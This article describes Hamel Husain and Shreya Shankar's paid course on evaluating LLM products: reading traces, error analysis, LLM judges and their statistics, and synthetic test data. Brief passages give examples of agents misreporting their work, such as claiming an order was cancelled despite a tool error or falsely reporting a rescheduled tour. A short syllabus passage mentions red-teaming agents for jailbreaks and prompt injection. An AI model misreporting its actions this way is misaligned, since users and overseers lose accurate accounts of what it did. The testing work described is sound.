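# Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's course on evaluating AI products

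## The course, its teachers and its materials

*AI Evals For Engineers & PMs* is a paid online course on testing software that runs on large language models. "Evals" is short for evaluations, and "PMs" are product managers. Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist, have taught the course since 2025 on Maven, a platform for live classes. It is for people who have put a language model into a product or are about to.

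When a company's chatbot works most of the time but customers complain about one kind of answer, a developer might rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. That fixes the bad answer, but nobody knows whether the new wording has spoiled other kinds of answer, because nobody was measuring them. In *Ship AI Products with Confidence*, the sign-up page for a free series of email lessons, Husain and Shankar describe developers who start "hacking at prompts without a clear strategy" and liken the result to a game of whack-a-mole.

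### Product evals and benchmarks

Husain uses the example of an order-cancellation agent to show why a team can't rely on the many test scores that model makers publish. The example comes from *AI Evals*, a free list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) that he writes with Shankar. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a shop's order system, as well as write text. Suppose a customer with two open orders asks the agent to cancel the headphones. The agent has to pick the right order, call the cancellation tool, wait for the tool to report success, and only then tell the customer that the order is cancelled.

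The model inside this agent may have an excellent score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, or on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on complex command-line tasks. Neither benchmark has access to the shop's systems, so the team can't learn much from either score about how often the wrong order disappears. The scores are even less useful to a team that has just rewritten its prompt, because the model is the same and its published scores won't change, however the new prompt affects customers.

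The team needs a product eval, which tests whether a particular AI product does what its makers want. It covers the model, the prompt, the tools, the document search and the surrounding code. A benchmark compares general-purpose models on shared tasks. Husain considers benchmarks useful for picking a model to start with.

To test the cancellation agent, someone first has to see what it did. A trace is the full record of what an AI system did with a request, including the messages, retrieved documents, tool calls and final answer. Husain warns that vendors of logging software define the word differently. For the headphones, the trace would include the customer's message, the list of open orders, the call to the cancellation tool with an order number, the tool's reply, and the agent's closing message. A person reading the trace might find that the tool returned an error but the agent still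 reported success, which the closing message alone would not reveal.

A program can easily catch some of these failures with a code-based check, which tests the output or its effects against a fixed rule. For instance, it can look in the database to see whether the headphones order, and no other, now has the status "cancelled". A second check could confirm that the tool's success reply comes before the closing message in the trace. Husain gives a similar example for an assistant that manages contacts, in which the test asks it to create a contact and then queries the database for exactly one matching record. These checks are fast, take little compute and give the same result every time.

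The course teaches students to build an LLM judge for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether an agent explained a refused cancellation in a way an annoyed customer could follow. The judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an output passes or fails on a stated criterion. Because it can be wrong, Husain and Shankar have teams compare its decisions with human ones before relying on it.

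With a set of evals, a team can run the same tests on the old prompt and the new one and compare the results. The course teaches teams to decide which tests to write by first reading traces and looking for real failures, a practice its teachers call error analysis.

### The teachers

Husain came to evaluation from data science. He was vice president of applied analytics at the consulting firm AlixPartners from 2011 to 2015, then worked at DataRobot, Airbnb and GitHub, according to *Hamel Husain*, a speaker profile from the AI Engineer conference series. At GitHub he led CodeSearchNet, a public dataset and challenge for searching code by meaning, in which people judged whether the results were relevant.

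He later founded Parlance Labs, a consultancy for companies building on language models. One client, Rechat, had a real-estate assistant named Lucy. Husain helped Rechat turn the mistakes people had observed in Lucy into inexpensive automatic tests, run those tests in its existing build process, and widen their coverage with invented requests from estate agents. This work included most of what the course later taught, in some form.

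Husain sometimes answers a client's question about evals by suggesting a change to the product. In *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* (2026), he recounts advising the founder of a tool that read the medical chart of a workers' compensation patient and wrote an expert report, often fifty pages or longer. A doctor could verify the report only by going back through the chart, which could take as long as writing it. Husain advised the founder to have the tool extract individual facts with links to their source pages, flag contradictions between exams, and assemble the report from what the doctor had already checked. This would give the doctor, and anyone who later wanted to test the tool, smaller things to verify.

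Husain now works in applied evals at OpenAI, according to his and Shankar's course page on Maven, *AI Evals For Engineers & PMs*. The page has no starting date for the job, but it looks recent, because Maven's catalogue entry for a September 2026 cohort described him only as a machine-learning engineer with 20 years of experience.

Shankar earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, researched machine-learning security at Google Brain, and became the first machine-learning engineer at Viaduct, a company that works with data from connected vehicles. She then completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2026. AI Engineer's *Shreya Shankar* lists her as a visiting assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with a tenure-track post in computer science there from 2027 and a courtesy appointment in its Human-Computer Interaction Institute.

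Shankar's best-known system is DocETL, open-source software for analysing large collections of documents with language models. She built it after journalists at Berkeley needed to analyse extensive public records, and public defenders and climate scientists have since used it. Her doctoral work also included interviews with 18 practitioners about how they keep machine-learning systems running once customers depend on them. The course draws directly on several papers about automated evaluators from the same doctoral work.

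Husain kept running into the same evaluation problems in his consulting, which led him to develop the course with Shankar, according to AI Engineer's *Parlance Labs*. Shankar wrote the curriculum and its companion book, according to her biography in *Building Effective Unstructured Data Systems*, the UChicago Data Science Institute's announcement of a talk she gave in February 2026.

### Enrolment

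The course grew quickly. In September 2025 Lenny Rachitsky, who runs a newsletter on building products, published Husain and Shankar's long guest article, *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (2025). His introduction credited the pair with training more than 2,000 product managers and engineers. Shankar's biography in MIT EECS Rising Stars' *Shreya Shankar* (2025) gives the same figure. By February 2026 her Chicago biography gave a figure of over 4,000, which she also used for a talk at MIT in March (MIT EECS's *Shreya Shankar “Building Effective Unstructured Data Systems”*). By the end of September 2026 the advertisement at the top of Husain's *Claude’s new auto eval tool* (2026) gave a figure above 5,000.

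These are the teachers' own counts, repeated in biographies and advertisements, and they do not separate students who finished the course from those who paid but dropped out. The number of companies those students came from is even vaguer. Shankar's 2025 biography gave it as more than 500, and Husain's homepage, *Hamel Husain’s Blog*, still lists more than 500, although the number of students has more than doubled. Either most of the new students came from the same companies or nobody has updated the figure.

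Rachitsky also called the course the highest-grossing on Maven. He gave no revenue figure, and the same introduction offered his readers 35% off with three days left to enrol, so his claim was as much promotion as reporting. Multiplying the list price by the number of students would not give the revenue, because discounts are available. Husain advertised 25% off the October 2026 cohort, the FAQ includes a 25% discount code for its readers, and colleagues who enrol together save at least 20%.

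### What students get, and how the syllabus has changed

The cohort that runs from January 30 to March 27, 2027 has a list price of $4,500. It includes 15 live sessions, which are recorded, and six optional coding assignments with solutions and video walkthroughs. Husain and Shankar estimate that the sessions take three to five hours a week and the assignments another one or two. Students also get a course reader of more than 200 pages, at least ten hours of office hours, a private discussion group and a certificate. Access does not expire, so students can watch the recordings at any time and attend every future cohort without paying again, which is useful because the course content keeps changing.

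The course's length has changed since 2025. In *Teaching*, a list of his courses and talks, Husain describes the first version as a four-week intensive. It followed *Mastering LLMs*, a 2024 survey course in which he covered evals alongside fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The September 2026 cohort still ran for four weeks, but the one that starts in January 2027 runs for eight.

In 2025 Husain and Shankar organised their teaching around a cycle of analysing, measuring and improving an existing product. Students learned to read its traces, sort the failures, write code-based checks or LLM judges for the important ones, and keep running those tests as the product changed. They also learned to generate synthetic data (test inputs from a language model) for products that had no users yet. Husain and Shankar gave separate guidance for long conversations, agents and retrieval-augmented generation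 (RAG), in which a system searches a set of documents and writes its answer from what it finds.

The current course starts a step earlier, with students building their own agent. The first lecture is "Building Agents You Can Evaluate", and the second continues the building and introduces synthetic data. Students set up their agent to record a trace of every run before they look for where it fails. This matches Husain's advice to the founder of the medical-report tool, which was to make the output easy to check and then write the tests. Building an agent probably also helps students who arrive without a product or customers, because it gives them traces to read.

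The new syllabus still covers reading traces, grouping failures and validating judges. It adds security work, in which students probe their agents for jailbreaks, unsafe tool calls and prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the model obeys as an instruction. Students add guardrails, which are checks that can stop a bad output or action while the product is running, and test whether these hold up under attack. Unlike the older material, this work requires teams to attempt attacks themselves, because traces from ordinary use may not reveal these weaknesses. The syllabus also includes experiments that aim to raise accuracy while lowering cost and delay.

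### The FAQ, the reader and the book

The course's FAQ grew out of students' questions. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison recommended it on his weblog in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, describing it as Husain's collection of the most common questions from the first months of the course. The earliest date on its opening question is July 3, 2025, in *Hamel's Blog*, the feed of Husain's site, where he and Shankar both appear as authors. The version of September 18, 2026 has about sixty questions, from what a trace is to how to evaluate a coding agent.

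Husain and Shankar open the FAQ with a warning that the answers are "sharp opinions about what works in most cases" and that readers should use their own judgment. They also revise it, so an answer quoted in 2025 may no longer be their advice. The free 17-part email series draws on the same questions and comes with an e-book version of the FAQ.

The course reader is for paying students, who receive it as soon as they enrol. It contains detailed lecture notes and is meant as a reference after the course.

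For everyone else there is now a book, Shankar and Husain (2026), *Evals for AI Engineers*. Its publisher, O'Reilly, lists it at 240 pages and dates it October 2026, and the Nordic bookseller Adlibris lists the paperback for October 31. Subscribers to O'Reilly's online library can read it now. The online version seems to be complete, since its estimated reading time is over six hours, up from about two and a half hours for an earlier preview with five of the ten planned chapters.

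The first five chapters were an introduction followed by the basics of language models and evaluation, error analysis, collaborative evaluation, and automated evaluators. The other five planned chapters were on multi-turn conversations, particular architectures and kinds of data, continuous integration and deployment (running the tests automatically whenever the software changes), interfaces for human review, and cost. The plan is close to the 2025 course, with cost added. No chapter title in it mentions attacks or guardrails, so readers may have to turn to the course for the security material.

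### The teachers' commercial interest

Husain and Shankar make money from the method they recommend. Parlance Labs sells both evaluation consulting and the course, and an advertisement for the course, with a discount code, appears between answers in the FAQ. This is a reason to read some of their advice with caution. For example, they report that 60–80% of development time on their own projects went to error analysis and evaluation. Companies that hire evaluation consultants are also likely to have unusual trouble with evaluation, so the share may be much lower elsewhere.

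The endorsements on the course page also need to be read with care. Six people, identified by name and job title, praise the teachers. Three of them, Eugene Yan, Bryan Bischof and Charles Frye, wrote *What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs* (2024) with Husain, Shankar and Jason Liu. A fourth, the chief executive George Siemens, had asked Husain for help with his company's products. These four are well placed to judge the teachers' competence, but three are their colleagues and one is a client.

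Husain and Shankar state on the same page that they develop the course independently, and that none of their current or former employers sponsors it or is affiliated with it. Those employers include OpenAI, and more than 50 of its staff had enrolled in the course by February 2026.

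## Finding out how a product fails

Error analysis means reading traces, noting what went wrong, grouping the notes into kinds of failure and counting each kind. Husain and Shankar recommend doing it before writing tests, because a team that writes tests first has to guess which failures to test for. Their usual example is Nurture Boss, a company whose AI assistant answers tenants and apartment-hunters by text message, phone and web chat, and books tours. The assistant already had its first customers when Husain began working with the company. Its makers had been checking it by using it themselves and wanted a more systematic way to find out what was going wrong.

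### Writing notes on traces

The team first collects about 100 traces that cover different users and tasks. A domain expert, who knows the users and the subject well enough to judge whether an output is acceptable, then reads at least 30 of them and notes anything that looks wrong. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call this open coding. The term comes from qualitative research, where people label interview passages without a fixed list of labels. Reviewers who use a checklist tend to miss problems that aren't on it, and people's standards for a good output change as they read.

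Husain and Shankar annotate several Nurture Boss traces in the podcast episode *How to Master AI Evals*. In one, a person texts to ask for a one-bedroom apartment with a bathroom that isn't connected to the bedroom. The assistant ignores the request and sends three apartments. When the person repeats it, the assistant promises to check but never does. It also writes in markdown, which web pages turn into bold type and links but text messages show as stray asterisks and brackets. Husain writes down all three problems and moves on.

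Another trace looks fine if you read only the assistant's messages. A person moving from California to Texas accepts the assistant's offer of a virtual tour, and the assistant confirms the booking. But the building doesn't offer virtual tours, so the booking tool has arranged an in-person one. When the person corrects the date, the assistant calls the same tool again and reports that it has rescheduled the tour. The building now has two bookings, and the person will probably miss both.

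Husain and Shankar advise beginners to record only the first failure in each trace, since later ones often follow from it. Here the offer of a tour that doesn't exist led to the wrong kind of booking. But the double booking is a separate problem, and a beginner who followed the rule strictly would leave it out. Husain noted both, which the current FAQ allows more experienced reviewers to do.

Reviewers record failures first and leave their causes for later. In the FAQ, Husain and Shankar give the example of a support agent that tells a customer an order has shipped but provides no tracking link. They want the reviewer to note the missing link even if the agent has no way to fetch one. The team can choose between a new prompt and a new feature once it knows how often the problem occurs, and reviewers get through more traces when they don't stop to diagnose. Husain estimates that someone who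 knows the system prompt needs 30 seconds or less per trace, so 100 traces would take under an hour. That pace is realistic for short text conversations but not for something like a fifty-page medical report.

### Grouping and counting the notes

In the podcast, Husain gives Claude, Anthropic's model, his notes on about 40 problems from roughly 100 traces and asks for five or six categories. Some of the categories, such as "capability limitations", are too broad for him to act on. Shankar objects to "temporal issues" because a colleague applying that label wouldn't know what to look for, whereas "date formatting error" would be clear.

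Husain rewrites the categories, has a model in his spreadsheet sort each note into one of them, and edits the notes and categories that fit badly. Researchers call this kind of grouping "axial coding." He regrets leaving out a "none of the above" option, which would have shown which notes needed a new category. Each category is a failure mode, a specific, recurring way the product fails, and a pivot table counts the notes in each.

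Husain (2025) reports in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* that three groups made up more than 60% of the problems with Nurture Boss's assistant: awkward or forgetful conversation, failure to hand a customer over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant also mishandled dates in 66% of requests like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team sorted the date failures into types, wrote tests for them and improved the assistant until it handled dates correctly 95% of the time, up from 33%.

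The 60% is a share of all the problems found, while the 66% is a failure rate for one kind of request. A product can fail at nearly every request of one kind and still get few complaints about it if people rarely make such requests. Counts also don't show how serious each failure is. Husain says in the podcast that a product manager might put handoff failures first, despite their lower count, because a missed handoff can do much more damage than a clumsy reply.

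The improvement in date handling is impressive, but Husain doesn't give the number of requests behind the percentages. The team also measured the improvement with tests it had built for the failures it was fixing, so new customers may have found other ways to confuse the assistant. Nurture Boss is also only one case, which Husain picked from more than 30 companies he had helped. The most convincing part of the story is that the founder, Jacob Carter, found so much to repair that his team needed several weeks for the fixes, and he put off building automated evals.

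### When to stop, and which traces to read

Husain and Shankar tell teams to keep reading traces until they stop finding new failure modes or revising the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. Husain's advice in March 2024 was looser. In a footnote that Willison (2024) quoted, he said to keep reading logs until you feel that you aren't learning anything new.

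That feeling can come too early. If a failure affects 5% of conversations, there is about a 21% chance that 30 randomly chosen traces will not include it (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). If it affects 1%, there is about a 37% chance that 100 traces will not include it. In a product with 10,000 conversations a day, the rarer failure would occur about 100 times daily, and a reviewer could easily reach saturation without seeing it.

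Teams can look for rare failures by choosing traces deliberately, but each method has its own blind spot. Husain and Shankar compare five:

| Method | How it picks traces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every trace has the same chance | Rare failures, if the batch is small |
| Clustering | Groups similar traces and takes some from each group | Differences that the grouping ignores |
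| Extreme values | Takes the slowest traces, or those with the most tool calls | Failures in traces of ordinary length and speed |
| Classifier | Takes traces that a model flags as likely failures | Kinds of failure the model doesn't know |
| User feedback | Takes traces that users complained about | Problems that users don't report |

They suggest starting with the exploratory methods at the top and relying more on the targeted ones as the team learns what to look for. Every batch should still include some random traces, so that the team might find problems it has no signal for yet.

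The random traces also show how common a failure is, which counts from the other methods don't. Suppose a team reads the 50 longest conversations and finds 20 botched handoffs. The team can't conclude that the assistant botches 40% of its handoffs or fails in 40% of its conversations, since conversations probably run long partly because a handoff went wrong. Even the varied starting sample that Husain and Shankar recommend has this problem, because clustering gives small groups of users more weight than they have in real traffic. Its counts are good enough for deciding what to look at next, but the team should use a random sample to estimate a failure rate.

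The reading also has to continue after launch. In Husain and Shankar's experience, a review cycle typically lasts two to four weeks and covers at least 100 new traces. They suggest reading another 10 to 20 unusual traces a week in between. A new feature, a change of model or a sudden rise in complaints is a reason to start again sooner.

### One expert or several

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", the final say on quality. This could be a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. Other people can offer opinions, but the team doesn't have to settle every disagreement before continuing. If a company thinks it needs five experts to judge one conversation, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad.

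They make an exception for large organisations and for products that serve several cultures or subjects. There, several people label the same traces independently, and the team measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 of the same 100 traces, fail the other 10, and give the same verdict on 88. Two people assigning passes and failures at random in those proportions would agree on about 82 traces (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, despite the 88% agreement. The reviewers would then discuss the 12 disputed traces, add a rule or an example to their written criteria for each kind of dispute, and relabel the affected traces. If they still disagreed, an expert would decide.

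Kappa can't be calculated when only one expert labels the traces, so nothing in the process reveals that expert's mistakes. *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, an Amazon paper on agents for business analytics, reports that a human reviewer mislabelled nine failures across two agents and corrected the labels only after automatic evaluators flagged them. Experts can also be inconsistent. Phillip Carter, who worked with Husain on a query assistant at the software company Honeycomb, noticed while grading its output that he had been judging some edge cases differently from others. A simple precaution would be to have a second person label a few dozen of the same traces, even if the first keeps the final say.

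Nurture Boss didn't follow the single-expert advice closely either. According to the newsletter version of *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Jacob Carter split the annotation among his developers, which let them get through dozens of conversations quickly. But in the podcast, Husain warns companies not to leave this work to developers unless the product is a coding tool. Nurture Boss's developers may have known its customers unusually well, or the date failures may have been obvious to anyone. Husain says elsewhere that even as an outsider to a specialised field, he often finds obvious faults, such as chatbots losing track when people send several short texts in a row.

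### Finding the step where an agent fails

An agent may take a dozen steps to answer one request, so noting only that it gave the wrong answer is not very useful. Husain and Shankar first ask whether the agent did what the user wanted. For each failed run, they record the last step that succeeded and the first that failed. They then count these pairs in a table with the last successful steps as rows and the first failed steps as columns.

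Their example in the FAQ is an agent that turns questions into SQL database queries and runs them. In twelve failures, the agent wrote a query (GenSQL) but failed to run it (ExecSQL). Only two failures fall between DecideTool, where the agent chooses a tool, and PlanCal, apparently a calendar-planning step. The team would investigate the twelve query failures first.

The table shows where a failure surfaced, but the cause may lie earlier. For example, an agent can write a query that names a column the database doesn't have, and the error won't appear until the agent tries to run the query. The counts also depend on how often the agent attempts each step. If it ran 1,000 queries and planned ten calendar entries, 12 query failures would be a rate of 1.2%, and two calendar failures would be a rate of 20%. A team can see both the count and the rate if it records the number of attempts beside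 each count.

### Starting without users

A team with no users has no traces to read. Husain suggests that its members use the product heavily and recruit friends to try it. The team can also generate synthetic data. Just asking a model for test questions tends to produce bland, similar ones, so Husain and Shankar have teams first plan how the questions should vary.

Take a recipe app. The team picks a few dimensions along which requests differ, preferably ones where it expects trouble:

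- dietary restriction: vegan, gluten-free or none
- cuisine: Italian, Asian or comfort food
- complexity: a simple request, a multi-step one or an edge case

Someone then writes 20 combinations by hand, each with one value from every dimension, such as (vegan, Italian, multi-step). A model adds more. In a separate prompt, a model turns each combination into a request a user might type. The FAQ's example for the vegan Italian combination is "I need a dairy-free lasagna recipe that I can prep the day before." Generating the combinations and the wording separately keeps the requests from sounding alike.

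Three dimensions with three values each allow only 27 combinations, so the 20 handwritten ones already cover most of them. The model is more useful for larger sets of combinations. For Rechat's real-estate assistant, Husain used four features, four situations and four kinds of customer, which makes 64 combinations. A team can have a program produce every combination and filter out the impossible ones, which ensures that the odd cases are included. Letting the model choose gives more realistic combinations but fewer rare ones.

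The combination behind the lasagna request was vegan, but the request only rules out dairy, so a recipe with beef would satisfy the request and still fail the test the team had in mind. This kind of mistake is easy to overlook in a set of several hundred requests. Husain's field guide tells teams to verify that each request triggers the intended situation. At Rechat, he kept a test database of property listings for this purpose. For example, a request meant to test how the assistant handles an empty search had to return no listings.

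The team runs the finished requests through the real product and reads the resulting traces as it would any others. It should not use the failure counts to predict how often real users will see each failure, because it chose the mix of requests. If a third of the recipe requests are vegan and the app fails on half of those, vegan failures appear in about 17% of the test set. If only 3% of real users' requests are vegan, the same fault affects 1.5% of all real requests.

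Synthetic requests can also be wrong in ways the team can't detect. Husain and Shankar warn that models miss the quirks of legal filings and medical records, write unrealistic text in languages with little training data, and misrepresent groups of people who rarely appear in training data. In medicine, law and emergency response, the subtle cases a model leaves out may have the worst consequences. In his March 2025 field guide, Husain was enthusiastic about synthetic data, which he said often became a permanent part of a company's testing. The current FAQ is more cautious, advising teams to compare synthetic examples with real ones as soon as they can and treating synthetic data as a last resort for products whose real traces are too private to read.

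### Whether a person has to read the traces

Reading is the slowest part of error analysis, and Husain and Shankar have changed their minds about how much a person must read. In July 2025, their FAQ recommended reading about 100 traces in sequence. Now an agent picks a varied sample, and a person annotates the first 30 traces without suggestions. The agent then searches the rest for similar failures, which the person accepts or rejects. The person continues until saturation but no longer has to read the whole pool in order. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool of Shankar's that goes further. While a person annotates, an agent updates the list of failure modes, checks earlier traces for each new mode, and uses the labels so far to choose what the person reads next.

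They keep the first 30 for a person because an agent's early guesses can influence what the reader notices. A model may also file complaints about "lag" under "performance issues", and then the team never learns that customers find the replies slow. In the podcast, someone pastes the bathroom conversation into ChatGPT. Its response identifies the ignored request about the bathroom, but also criticizes the assistant for showing only three apartments, which Husain considers sensible in a text message. It misses the markdown. Husain says ChatGPT had no way to tell that the reply was a text message, although the system prompt in the trace mentions text messages. A better model, or the same one with clearer instructions, might well have caught the markdown.

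Companies that sell evaluation tools have tried to automate more of the error analysis. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* reports that at almost every step, the company could do much better than putting everything into one prompt for an LLM judge by choosing more carefully what information the model received and adding older machine-learning methods. Atla still built its tools so that people inspect traces at each automated step.

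In September 2026 Husain tried a plugin from Anthropic that builds evals inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. He and a colleague, Isaac Flath, livestreamed the trial on traces from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin began with a menu of possible failures and asked them to choose one to turn into a test, before they had read any conversations. They took the recommended option, the rules for transferring a call, as Husain expected most users would. The plugin then bundled four checks into a single pass or fail:

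- whether the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once
- whether it said anything between the caller's consent and the transfer
- whether it spoke during or after the transfer
- whether it mentioned the workings of its tools aloud

Husain thought only the first of the four rules needed an LLM judge and that ordinary code could check the rest. A failed result also wouldn't show the team which rule the assistant had broken. The plugin prompted them to say whether they would have scored any case differently, but it gave them totals without the conversations, so they couldn't answer.

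Yet the plugin found problems with human handoff, formatting and voice calls that other automatic tools had missed, and Husain called this the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for failures in one pass. For the other tools, he linked to *Do Automated Evals Work?*, a Parlance Labs study that, according to his site, compared automated results with people's labels on 100 traces. He agreed with much of Anthropic's announcement, which he said stressed looking at data and choosing samples intelligently, but he complained that the plugin's workflow didn't start with those steps.

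The podcast and the livestream are demonstrations rather than controlled comparisons. In each, the people trying the tool already believed in reading traces first. They tried it on one product, and nobody counted how many important failures the tool and a careful reader each found. The Parlance Labs study is closer to a test because it has human labels to compare against, but the Amazon reviewer's nine corrections suggest that those labels can be wrong too. A fairer trial would give the same traces to people working alone, a tool working alone, and people using a tool. Other experts would then judge all the findings without knowing which group they came from.

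For now the evidence favours using both models and people, because models find failures that people overlook, and people know things about a product that its traces don't contain, such as whether the building offers virtual tours. Husain decided not to adopt Anthropic's plugin for the time being and kept to the instructions for coding agents that he and Shankar had written. The plugin's author told him it would change in response to his criticisms, so later versions may let users read some conversations before they choose a test.

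## Turning failures into tests and improving the product

Once a team has counted its failure modes, Husain and Shankar recommend trying to fix them before deciding which ones need an automatic test. Many failures come from preferences that nobody put in the prompt, such as short answers or a certain format. For instance, one more line in the prompt might have kept markdown out of the text messages from Nurture Boss's assistant.

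If a failure persists, the team looks for a fixed rule that can detect it. A search for asterisks in outgoing texts takes so little effort that the team may as well keep it even after the new prompt seems to work. An LLM judge is the last choice because it needs at least 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and time from developers, product managers and domain experts. Husain reserves LLM judges for failures that need judgment and that the team will work on repeatedly.

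### When a rule can replace a judge

Sometimes it takes a domain expert to see that a simple rule can do the job of an LLM judge. The blogger Steve (2026) describes in *Eval Theatre* how Teresa Torres tested an AI coach she had built for people who interview customers. The coach sometimes suggested questions that were too general, such as asking about a person's typical morning routine. Torres knew that these questions almost always contained words like "usually", "typically" or "in general". A short program that looked for those words caught nearly everything a human reviewer caught, with very few false alarms.

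Similar programs can be worthless. Steve also describes a customer-support chatbot whose evaluator matched keywords and counted references. An AI agent auditing the chatbot concluded that the scores were unrelated to whether customers got help. The agent replaced the evaluator with a judge, which immediately found problems that the old scores had missed.

Husain says a code check needs no human labels if it tests a condition directly, such as an order's status in a database. Torres's word list is an indirect check, since a question can be too general without containing any of the listed words. A team that relies on such a list should compare its results with an expert's labels, as it would for a judge.

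### One failure mode per judge, pass or fail

According to Husain, the most common mistake with judges is using a single judge to check for too many kinds of error. He and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each failure mode, such as one that checks only whether an apartment assistant transferred a customer who needed a human. If that judge flags more conversations, the team knows to investigate handoffs, whereas a drop in "conversation quality" could have many causes. The team should also give the judge only the relevant parts of the trace, because extra text can make it less accurate.

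Husain and Shankar prefer pass-or-fail judgments to ratings from 1 to 5. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they often pick a middle score to avoid a hard decision.

A binary label loses information. Suppose an agent used to explain a refused cancellation rudely and incorrectly, and after a prompt change it is polite but still leaves out the reason. Both versions fail, so the team sees no progress. Husain and Shankar recommend splitting the quality being judged into several binary checks. If a reply should contain five facts, the team checks for each one and can see the reply improve from two facts to four. This works well for facts but less well for qualities like tone, which have no obvious parts.

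Husain also says that ratings need larger samples than pass/fail judgments to show a difference, but that depends on how consistently experts use the scale. If they used it consistently, a five-point rating would carry more information than a pass or fail, and a team would usually need fewer examples. A team that wants ratings could check this by having its expert score the same traces twice, a few weeks apart, and seeing how often the scores change.

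Managers often want one number for all the checks. Husain suggests reporting the share of examples that pass every check, with the result for each check available for anyone who wants more detail. This number falls as the team adds checks. With ten independent checks that each pass 98% of examples, about 82% of examples pass them all (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). He also suggests reporting a separate figure for failures serious enough to block a release. He discourages complicated weighted scores, because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 doesn't show what improved for users.

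### Checking the judge against an expert

Before a team relies on a judge, a domain expert labels 100 to 200 examples for its failure mode. The team divides them into three sets:

- 10–20% for examples that may go into the judge's prompt
- 40–45% for development, where the team compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's and revises the prompt
- 40–45% for one final test

The team keeps the test set aside because every revision fits the judge's prompt more closely to the development examples. After many rounds, the judge may do well on those examples but badly on new ones. If the judge does much worse on the test set than on the development examples and the team revises the prompt again, the team needs a new test set.

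A disagreement between the judge and the expert may come from vague instructions, missing context or a wrong label. Husain advises people to read some disagreements before they use software that rewrites prompts, since better wording can't supply a missing document. Steve gives an example from Anthropic. In its first runs as a software tester, Claude would find a real problem, decide it wasn't serious and approve the work. It graded sensibly after people spent several rounds reading its logs and looking for verdicts that differed from their own.

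Husain also recommends 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the development and test sets, when possible. His minimum of 100 labels is too few for this, because it leaves at most 45 examples for the test set. A team needs at least 134 labels to have 30 passes and 30 failures in each set, and more than 220 to have 50 of each.

Failures are usually harder to find than passes. If 1% of traces contain the failure, a team would have to read about 5,000 random traces to collect 50 failures. It will probably search for likely failures instead, but it shouldn't search only with an early version of the judge, because the test set would then leave out the failures that the judge misses and make the judge look better than it is.

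The team measures the judge with two rates. A "positive" here is an output with a failure, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the judge flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good outputs that it passes. A judge that flags eight of ten failures has a TPR of 80%, and one that passes 95 of 100 good outputs has a TNR of 95%.

An invented example shows why teams need both. Suppose this judge reads 10,000 traces and 1% of them are failures:

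| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The judge agrees with the expert on 9,485 traces, or about 95%. A judge that passed every trace would agree with the expert on 99% of them but find no failures.

The 495 false alarms may still be acceptable, since a person can check 575 flagged traces much faster than 10,000. They would be a serious problem if the judge blocked replies before customers saw them, because 495 customers would lose a good answer. Husain would almost never use a judge as a guardrail, both for this reason and because judges are slow.

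### Estimating the real failure rate

The share of traces that a judge flags is not the product's failure rate, because the judge misses some failures and raises false alarms. A team that knows the TPR and TNR can correct for both:

true failure rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (TPR − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 1 − TNR. If the same judge flags 14% of a random sample from another product, the estimated failure rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 12%. As a check, in 100 traces with 12 failures, the judge would flag 9.6 of the failures and 4.4 of the 88 good outputs, for a total of 14.

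The estimate's accuracy depends on the two rates used to calculate it. If the judge caught 40 of 50 failures in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from about 67% to 89%. That uncertainty alone would put the failure rate anywhere from 11% to 15%.

Uncertainty about the TNR can affect the estimated failure rate more. If the judge passed 48 of 50 good outputs, its TNR could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. With a TPR of 80% and 14% of traces flagged, the true failure rate could then be as low as 1% or as high as 16%. A test set of the recommended size can therefore show that a judge is useful without giving a precise failure rate. Labelling a few hundred more good outputs, which are easy to find, would narrow the range.

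The correction becomes unreliable when a judge is close to chance. If it flags 55% of failures and 50% of good outputs, the formula divides by the difference, 0.05, so flagging one more percentage point of outputs adds 20 points to the estimate. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero.

It also fails when real traffic differs from the test set. Suppose the product adds voice calls, and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 10% while the product still fails 12% of the time. The judge would flag 18.4% of traces, and correcting that figure with the old TNR would give a failure rate of about 18%. The team would then look for a fault in the product, even though the judge was what had changed and needed new labels.

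### Whether the judge and the product can share a model

Husain says that a team can usually use the same model for its product and its judge. The judge has a different, narrower task, and the team will find out from the human labels whether the judge does it well. Adding another model provider can also be a lot of work for some companies.

But models tend to favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested pass/fail judging on one criterion at a time, which is close to what the course teaches. Twelve models judged their own and one another's answers on tasks where a program could determine the right verdict. The paper compared how often each judge passed its own failed answers with how often it passed those of unrelated models.

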